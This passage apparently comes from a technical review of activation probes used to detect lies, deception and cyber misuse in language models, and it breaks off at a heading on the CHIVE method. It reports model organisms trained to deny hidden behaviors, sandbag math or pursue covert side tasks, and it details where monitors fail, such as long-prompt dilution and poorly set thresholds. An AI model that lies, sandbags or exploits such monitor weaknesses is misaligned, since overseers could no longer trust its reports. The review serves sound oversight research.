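A probe that scores 0.1 as a truth detector must score 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does internally. Jayabahu calls the complete agreement of two labels on the training data "perfect aliasing".

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on the game by rewarding good play, until it lied to rivals on every test trial. Over three such training runs, final-layer probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, because they ranked those trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer. The low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it, since probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

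The labels don't determine whether an ally-fitted probe will reverse. With one set of training settings, Llama 3.1 8B learned to always lie to rivals, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056. With other settings, the model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.815. A probe with mixed fitting scored 1.000 in both cases.

These results come from one game with one-letter answers. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-fitted ones, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from separating the two labels. More seriously, the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16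 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. However, none of the models reliably deceived rivals in that version, so it has no equivalent of the main result. The experiments also don't establish that the model uses the direction the mixed probe found, although it must use the bit somehow to state its opposite correctly every time.

### Refitting the probe for every prompt

Researchers who compare several prompts often fit a new probe for each one. Jayabahu did this for 14 system prompts that told Llama 3.1 8B, in different words, to deceive rivals. The probes were fitted on trials with allies and scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on trials with rivals, as though some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth and others had not. Jayabahu then applied a single probe, fitted under a fifteenth prompt, to the other 14 without changing it, and it scored between 0.875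 and 1.000.

On the prompt with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, so the usual check would not have favored either. The model's behavior didn't explain why the refitted probes' scores varied so much across prompts. Under two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

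A frozen probe can also mislead, because it can fail even when the information is still available. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit and applied it to the version where the model must infer the bit, the probe's score fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma. Refitted probes reached 1.000 in the same setting. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores, since a refitted probe tests whether the information is still available anywhere, while a frozen probe tests whether it is still where the original probe found it.

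Several experiments described earlier used refitted directions, including the comparisons of assistant axes across languages and of truth directions with and without a relevant passage. Some of the change they measured could have come from the fitting.

### Truth, instructions and roles

Perfect aliasing is a good explanation for the first reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma, on opposite day. To fix it, they added opposite-day questions to the probe's training data, a form of mixed fitting that separates truth from the expected answer. But the refitted probe still reversed in the conversation about chakras.

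A third property, what the current role believes, may still have matched the truth throughout the new training data. Someone playing opposite day says false things but knows they are false, so the speaker believes the true answer on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. Belief and truth differ only when the role sincerely accepts something false, as in the chakras conversation. A probe that had learned the role's beliefs would fit every training example and then reverse in that conversation. This explanation is an inference from how Lampinen and colleagues built their training set, and they did not test it.

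The best evidence against it comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who trained a probe on similar data and tested it on models playing roles. Their dataset has 8,916 answers from three models, including the Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues used. For each question, the model gave a true answer as a helpful assistant and a false one in character, for example as a medieval physician or a citizen of the state in Orwell's *1984*. In the simple version of the test, each answer comes after the system prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the harder version, both answers come after the character's prompt.

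They also built a test in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the model is told to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
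| The same, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

The second probe is their own. Its training data differ from the first probe's only in one additional topic and in the questions where the system prompt orders a false answer, which are much like opposite day. The training data contain no characters with false beliefs, but the probe still marked such characters' beliefs as false. Its score never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models under either kind of prompt.

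So a probe can still follow truth when its training data don't separate truth from a role's beliefs, even in the model where the conversations produced a reversal. The two experiments differ in other ways. Von Klinski and colleagues set up each role with a short system prompt and asked a single question, whereas the chakras role developed over several turns. They also read the activations at the end of a whole sentence rather than at a bare "Yes" or "No". Running their probe on the chakras conversation would be a direct test, but they studied only single-turn exchanges.

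Their probe may have blind spots too. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for confusions of this kind, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It must have been tracking something they had not thought to test.

### Combinations of two features

In the ally game, the prescribed answer is the exclusive-or of the true bit and whether the user is a rival, so it is 1 when exactly one of these is 1. If the user is always an ally, the prescribed answer is always the same as the true bit.

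Models seem to represent combinations like this even when they have no obvious use for them. In Llama 2 13B, linear probes could tell whether a sentence had exactly one of two unrelated properties, beginning with "Alice:" or containing a negation. In another model, a similar test worked less well, with accuracy above 90% for each property but at most 75% for the combination. The combinations may be a side effect. If a model represents one property slightly differently whenever the other is present, a probe can pick up the difference.

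This gives probes a general way to fail. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction with strength t, and the exclusive-or of truth and some second property along a perpendicular direction with strength u. The second property never varies in the training data, so the two always agree there. True examples have the coordinates (t, u) and false ones (−t, −u), and the fitted probe points along (t, u). It gives a true example a score of

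t² + u².

When the second property changes, the exclusive-or flips. A true example now has the coordinates (t, −u), and its score is

t² − u².

A probe with t = 3 and u = 1 and a probe with t = 1 and u = 3 are both perfect on the training data. The first probe's score falls from 10 to 8, so it still works, while the second's falls from 10 to −8, so it is reversed.

This simple geometry fits the ally game well. In the models where the final-layer probe reversed, ally-fitted probes at earlier layers still detected the truth perfectly, as we would expect if the prescribed answer became stronger than the truth only in later layers. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the ally-fitted and mixed directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59. In this simple geometry, a cosine below 0.71 means that u is larger than t.

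The same picture may also explain why the directions that Yang, Chan and colleagues computed separately for honest and lying models began parallel, passed through a right angle and ended nearly opposite. Directions fitted separately in the two situations would be (t, u) and (t, −u), with cosine (t² − u²) / (t² + u²). As u grows relative to t across layers, the cosine falls from 1 through 0 toward −1, even if the underlying directions never turn. This too is an inference, and it doesn't rule out a real rotation.

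A researcher can vary negation or the speaker's role in the training data, but not every property a model represents. A thousand properties have 499,500 pairwise combinations. Probes often work on new kinds of text, which they would almost never do if every combination were as strong as truth, so most combinations must be weak. If each had a tenth of the strength of truth, a hundred would have to flip at once to bring the score to zero. Probes should then get gradually worse as text becomes less like their training data, and they usually do.

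Jayabahu cites a 2024 study by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which found that a truth direction fitted only on affirmative statements mixed general truth with a component that depends on negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

### The prompts behind a deception probe

Deception probes face the same problem, because researchers usually produce the training examples with instructions. In a widely used method that Apollo Research introduced in 2025, each simple fact appears twice, once after a system prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the fact. It doesn't see the last five tokens of the fact, so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true. The training labels record which instruction the model received, which may or may not coincide with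 lying.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. All the probes were scored on the same examples, so the differences in score came from the probes rather than from the model's behavior.

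They then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. Probes trained with the standard pair of prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, and a single better pair, chosen on separate data, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset from a list of deception types, such as bluffing and concealment, raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset in which models contradict known facts under pressure. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

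The 0.797 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each best pair after seeing the test results. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored far higher, at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So in nearly every dataset some direction separates deceptive answers from honest ones, but the direction learned from one set of instructions often matches it poorly. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception they fear and train a probe for it. This helps only if developers can guess the kind in advance.

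### Instructed and spontaneous lies

A deployed model that deceives its users has usually not been instructed to do so. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared models that were instructed to deceive with models that were not. In their scenarios, the system prompt contains a sensitive fact, and a user asks a question that the fact bears on. For instance, a logistics assistant knows that a shelter received only 60% of its promised food, and the program coordinator asks how deliveries are going. The instructed models gave most of the deceptive answers, but the uninstructed models gave some too.

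Across all deceptive answers, the detector's AUROC was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. But at the threshold used, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

This was hard to see in the overall score because spontaneous lies were rare, making up 271 of 2,979 deceptive answers in the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 in the larger. When all lies are compared with the same honest answers, the overall AUROC is an average over the lies. If 91% of the lies have an AUROC of 0.98 and the other 9% are at chance (0.5), the overall AUROC is 0.91 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.94.

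Spontaneous lies might also come from unusual scenarios, so the team compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same question. The probability that the lie scored higher was 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies, depending on the model and the detector's training data, and 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one scenario, both answers included the fact that explosives had passed through a checkpoint, and the detector scored both 0.09. An ideal detector might well do the same. The cases being compared therefore differ both in whether the model had an instruction and in how blatant the lie was.

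*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave Llama an incentive to deceive, and a language model labeled the answers as honest or deceptive.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 |
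| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 |

Most of the signal appeared while the model was writing its answer. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored only 0.604 on spontaneous lies, so the higher scores seem unlikely to come mainly from detecting which scenarios lead the model to lie.

The directions for spontaneous and instructed lies had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, so they overlap only partly. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, and that a probe that can detect those also detects the obvious ones. The source of the labels may also matter. Labels for spontaneous lies came from judging the answers, while labels for instructed lies came from the prompts. A probe trained on instructed lies can therefore do well by detecting the instruction, as with Apollo's method.

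Transfer was much worse for probes that classified the type of lie. A classifier trained on instructed lies recognized 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. A detector can therefore be able to detect lies but unreliable at identifying their type. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

### Lies that come from training

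A model can also lie because its training taught it to. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular flaw. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may repeat the sentence without representing it as false. It isn't lying in either case, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the sentence hasn't made an error.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute therefore built 13 model organisms and checked what each one believed. The researchers gave two Qwen models hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly on math questions in English, and trained them to deny these behaviors when asked. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only answers where this reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some beliefs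 indirectly. One organism, trained to believe that its user was a woman, used feminine forms when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, but told the user that it had no information about their gender.

They compared detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians.

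| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favors it because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning.

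Apollo's probe still ranked many lies learned in training above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers to everyday requests. That threshold didn't work well for questions about hidden behavior, which explains part of the failure.

To find out what caused the rest, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in an ordinary model's system prompt, without any training. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions did badly even without the training, so this style of lie was already a problem for them. The "did you lie?" probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its later drop.

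They also reran the original evaluation of Apollo's probe. In the published result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

Training Apollo's probe on data with more varied instructions, from Natarajan and colleagues, did not help. Its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

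### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported the best results so far in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), with probes trained on 163,016 transcripts. Their dataset has 28 families, including deception games, false reports about tool use, and disreputable personas. The probes are meant to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. The training transcripts usually show what is true, so the labels hold for any competent model.

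About three quarters of the transcripts extend an existing conversation with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of "Yes" or "No". After an honest answer, "Yes" is true and "No" is a lie, while after a dishonest answer the reverse holds. If all four cases are equally common, a probe can't succeed by detecting only the word "Yes" or only whether the first answer was honest, because the label is the exclusive-or of the two. This is mixed fitting on a large scale, and it separates labels that coincide in simpler training sets.

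The team tried four kinds of probe, including small neural networks that read many layers and tokens at once. They tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some of the agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the team inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible replies. The best probe AUROCs on two collections of tasks were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions. Those monitors also used far more compute. The probes were still improving at the largest amount of training data tested.

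The advantage was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for steps taken after a side task had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. However, the team set every detector's threshold using honest steps from the test itself. A developer would have to set the threshold beforehand, which was one of the things that failed in the experiments by Cooney and colleagues.

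The agents had instructions to pursue the side task, so these results are weak evidence about spontaneous deception. A test on political questions provides better evidence. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers on politically sensitive subjects, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But the test used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly false or fully truthful. It left out partly misleading answers, the kind that the detector in the food-delivery scenarios missed.

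The probes also did much better than earlier ones at detecting lies that models had been trained to tell. The team tested one version of each of the seven types of model organism that Cooney and colleagues had built, and an eighth of its own. The team asked each model about a hidden goal that it either had or didn't have, and the probe had to separate false denials from honest ones.

| Organism | AUROC |
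|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Believes the user is a man | 0.83 |
| Believes the user is a woman | 0.81 |
| Does badly on math on purpose | 0.63 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.62 to 0.75 in the earlier study, because the questions and the selection of answers differ. A simpler method is to ask the organism whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". This did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

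The probe's AUROC on the math organism rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism doing badly on purpose. The team takes this as evidence that, without the example, the organism may not believe that it has the goal it denies. The probe's failure without the example may therefore not be due to a flaw in the probe.

The same question arises with the eighth organism, whose behavior depends on the system prompt. When the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer hardware toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. With a free-tier user, it behaves normally but still denies the goal if asked. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the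 free-tier persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is right in both cases, but a developer who questioned the model only as a free user would not find the goal.

The dataset is also limited, since it consists mostly of artificial conversations and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning. The team warns that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments. In the longer agent tasks, the probes raised too many unless the follow-up question was specifically about a hidden side task.

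## Google's misuse probes, from short prompts to long ones

The lie detectors in the previous section often failed because their training labels fitted more than one property. A probe with clear labels can also fail because prompts get longer. Google DeepMind ran into this problem while building probes to detect misuse of its Gemini language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments, which informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini.

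The probes monitor user input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not its replies, for requests for help with cyberattacks. A score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard. A developer could instead have a second language model check every prompt, but one about as capable as Gemini might double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

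### What the probes learned from

Harmful cybersecurity requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because security staff and students ask about the same subjects as attackers. A student may want to know how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, for example. The team therefore tested the probes on benign security questions as well as ordinary traffic.

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
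|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short benign security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Benign multi-turn conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| Long prompts containing an attack | no | no | yes |

According to the paper, the training data contained 3,175 prompts, including only 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests until the prompts approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the harmful long prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers set each probe's threshold on the validation data, which contained only short prompts, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily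 as a missed attack.

### From token scores to a prompt score

A probe can score every token, but the developer needs one score for the whole prompt. Combining the token scores is called pooling. If s_j is the score of token j in a prompt of n tokens, the simplest rule is the mean,

(1/n) Σ s_j.

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose mean score is above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the mean is (200 − 50) / 100 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the mean is (200 − 9,950) / 10,000, or about −0.98, so the probe misses the same request. The mean falls below 0 once the prompt exceeds 250 tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already noticed this weakness in probes for Anthropic's Claude models (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

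Attention pooling lets the probe learn which tokens should count more:

Σ exp(r_j) s_j / Σ exp(r_j),

where r_j is a second learned score. If r_j is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts as much as 148 others. At 10,000 tokens the pooled score is about 1.1, so the probe catches the request. At 900,000 tokens it is about −0.96. Attention pooling therefore postpones the dilution, and short training prompts don't require weights extreme enough to prevent it.

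The maximum, max s_j, is 4 at any length, but longer benign prompts have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each benign token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm on a prompt of n tokens would be 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000. In real text, high scores tend to cluster, which lowers this probability, but it still grows with length.

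Kramár and colleagues compromised by selecting a probe that takes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Extra text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a window's average, and one odd token is less likely to push it over the threshold.

### What the new designs fixed

The table shows false alarms on ordinary requests and the share of attacks missed, in percent.

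| Detector | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.88 | 43.97 | 8.35 | 0.0 | 2.70 |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
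| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

The long prompts produced the errors expected from the arithmetic. Mean and attention pooling missed most of the attacks, while taking the maximum caught them all but flagged 44% of ordinary prompts. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but in their results these probes raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 88% of attacks.) The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, missed few attacks and raised few false alarms.

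An automated search with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, found another design that did about as well. This design's success is weaker evidence that training on short prompts is enough, because the search used some long prompts as feedback.

Training on long prompts also fixed the ordinary attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive. On public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did at least as well as the window designs, so a developer who tested only on such data would have had no reason to prefer the windows.

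The new pooling rules helped much less with multi-turn attacks, in which the user's intent becomes clear only gradually. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of the benign conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a suitable design. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might well help, but the experiments don't show by how much. All the detectors also missed some prompts written to evade them.

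### Other ways to combine the evidence

Using windows doesn't prevent false alarms on benign text that is full of alarming words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for biological and chemical weapons raised false alarms on expert discussions because a few technical terms dominated the score. They trained a probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, with a penalty for uneven scores within benign text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The eight windows can overlap, so one extreme token could still raise all their scores, though the penalty discourages this.

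Another approach avoids pooling by adding a question to the end of the prompt and reading the activation there, so that the model's own attention combines the evidence. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that such a question consistently improved the detection of malicious inputs on benchmarks the probe wasn't trained on. Even a question with no real criterion improved the ranking of prompts, and naming the real criterion improved precision at low false-alarm rates. The tests used only single-turn chat prompts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the extra text uses about 3% of the main model's computation, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary probe. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

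Alfano, Stein and colleagues (November 2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used a probe that updates a small memory at every token. They trained it on more than a million labeled passages from conversations with agents, up to 221,000 tokens long. With thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages. A classifier based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. On 3,217 benign coding sessions, some a million tokens long, the probe flagged 0.56%, compared with 1.62% for attention pooling.

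The language-model classifiers flagged even fewer of those sessions, at most 0.09%, although they judged whole sessions rather than every token. At low false-alarm rates, they also outperformed the probe on isolated requests, which are much shorter than the conversations in its training data. Training on long inputs therefore doesn't guarantee the best performance on short ones.

### Whether the pooling or the activations changed

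A probe can fail on long prompts because its pooling rule stops working, or because the activations no longer relate to harmfulness as they did in training. A developer can tell which by comparing the probe's token scores for a harmful request on its own with its scores for the same request inside a long prompt. If the scores match, the pooling rule caused the failure.

When one of Google's prompts begins with the request, the text that follows can't change the request's activations, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The mean probe missed 99% of long attacks, including nearly all of those that began with the request, and pooling must be responsible for the misses in that group. Activations for requests at the end could have changed, because nearly a million tokens of code came before them. But the selected probe missed only 3% of long attacks overall. If the three positions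 were about equally common, failing at any one of them would have made it miss about a third of the attacks. The probe must therefore have responded to the harmful tokens in much the same way in all three positions.

Alfano and colleagues found some evidence of a problem other than dilution. Probes and language-model classifiers all became worse at detecting harmful passages as the preceding text grew longer. One of the probes scores tokens individually, with at most some local smoothing, so dilution can't explain its decline. But only 29 conversations had 128,000 tokens or more before a passage, and content differed between short and long conversations, so length may not be the cause.

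### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade combines a cheap probe with an expensive classifier. In Google's version, the probe decides alone when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and a language model judges the prompts in between. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower error than Flash alone on the team's weighted measure, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars overlap in most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

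Cunningham and colleagues had also found that a cascade could slightly outperform its stronger classifier. They think this is because the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the probe filters out many harmless prompts that the stronger classifier would have flagged, but few real attacks. The average compute per harmless prompt is C₁ + f · C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute used by the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts passed to the second. If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, the second stage uses as much as the main model, and f = 5%, the cascade uses 5.1% of the main model's compute.

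A cascade can correct the probe only when the probe's score is uncertain. In the worked example, the mean probe gives the 10,000-token attack a score of −0.98, and a completely benign prompt would get −1. A threshold low enough to forward the attack to the next stage would also forward many harmless prompts. A cascade therefore still needs a pooling rule that works on long inputs.

### When the same information needs a different probe

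In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied a case where pooling can't be the main cause. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They scored how well each probe ranked the answers by reliability, with 1 for the best possible ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative scores for rankings worse than random. The table shows the results for one of the most robust probes, a small neural network that reads a middle layer.

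| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
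| No probe (the model's own probability for its answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers, the model's own probability beat this probe in every row except Llama's first, and it needs no training data at all.

The short answers averaged about two words, so averaging activations over their tokens could dilute the signal only a little. The probes used this pooling rule, which was the most robust of those tested, scoring 0.27 under shift compared with 0.20 for reading only the last token. The best pooling rule evidently depends on the property being probed, since correctness belongs to an answer as a whole, whereas one sentence can make a million-token prompt harmful.

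Here too, the activations still contained information about correctness, since linear probes could perform well when the researchers trained and tested them within each dataset. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. Jayabahu found the same contrast between refitted and frozen probes in the game with allies and rivals.

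The labels explain some of the failure on long answers. The table's measure of correctness is an automatic score of factual consistency. When the team used GPT-5's judgments for both training and testing instead, a probe trained on a different task scored 0.46 on Llama's long answers to biomedical questions, up from 0.19 with the automatic score. Changing the task also changed the length and difficulty of the answers, so the experiments can't separate the effects of all three.

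Developers can partly repair a changed relationship. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a set of anchor examples instead of by its raw values. This method raised a probe's AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 when the probe was moved from one set of math problems (MATH) to another (GSM8K).

Stacey and colleagues tried relying less on the probe when an input looked unfamiliar. Their method measures how far an answer's activations are from the training data and gives more weight to the model's own probability as that distance grows. On Llama's short answers, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 to 0.61 under shift. In the three largest shifts, its score exactly matched that of the model's probability alone, so it had in effect stopped using the probe. The method failed on long answers, where the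 model's probability is no better than guessing. It can still protect against a probe that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar input, unlike a cascade based only on the probe's score.

### A probe that kept its advantage

Some frozen probes still work under shift. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight noun-action pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. A linear probe read the activation at the end of the question and predicted the matching action. When the model answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy was still, on average, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from choosing among the eight actions at random.

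The researchers used disagreement between the probe and the model to detect errors. Their score is the probe's confidence if the probe agrees with the model's answer, and the negative of that confidence if it disagrees. Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence did.

They then froze the probes for six models and changed the words, the filler text or the amount of filler. The score kept an advantage in all six models under each change, averaging 0.100. When they combined two changes, the score kept an advantage in five models, but in OLMoE-1B-7B it fell below the model's own confidence by 0.081 in one combination and 0.149 in the other.

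The task probably explains much of the difference from the correctness probes. Every question required looking up a pair stated in the prompt, and the probe always read the activation just before a one-word answer. The three shifts changed only the material around that lookup. Stacey and colleagues, by contrast, moved probes between tasks as different as trivia and summarization, where an answer can be wrong for different reasons.

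The two studies also report different quantities. The binding study reports how much the disagreement score's AUROC exceeds that of the model's confidence, but not the AUROC itself, so both AUROCs could have fallen under shift while the gap remained. Confidence is also a fairly weak baseline. Before any shift, the disagreement score beat the entropy of the model's answer, another measure of uncertainty, by only 0.025, which is within the margin of error.

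The advantage also depended on how the prompt defined the pairs. In some variants, a later instruction replaced a pair, or a pair applied only within a specified part of the prompt. On the questions the model got wrong in these variants, the probe did hardly better than choosing at random among the actions present.

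## Predicting how a model would behave if its prompt were different

An explanation that accounts for context should predict what happens when the context changes. If a misleading name in a user's code caused a model's mistake, changing the name should prevent the mistake. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* as how well an explanation lets people infer a model's output on related inputs.

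Applying the standard requires many behaviors with tested causes. Most earlier studies planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer to a question, and checked whether removing it changed the model's answer. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues) introduced CHIVE, an automated method that finds odd behavior on real prompts and tests what causes it.

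### How CHIVE works

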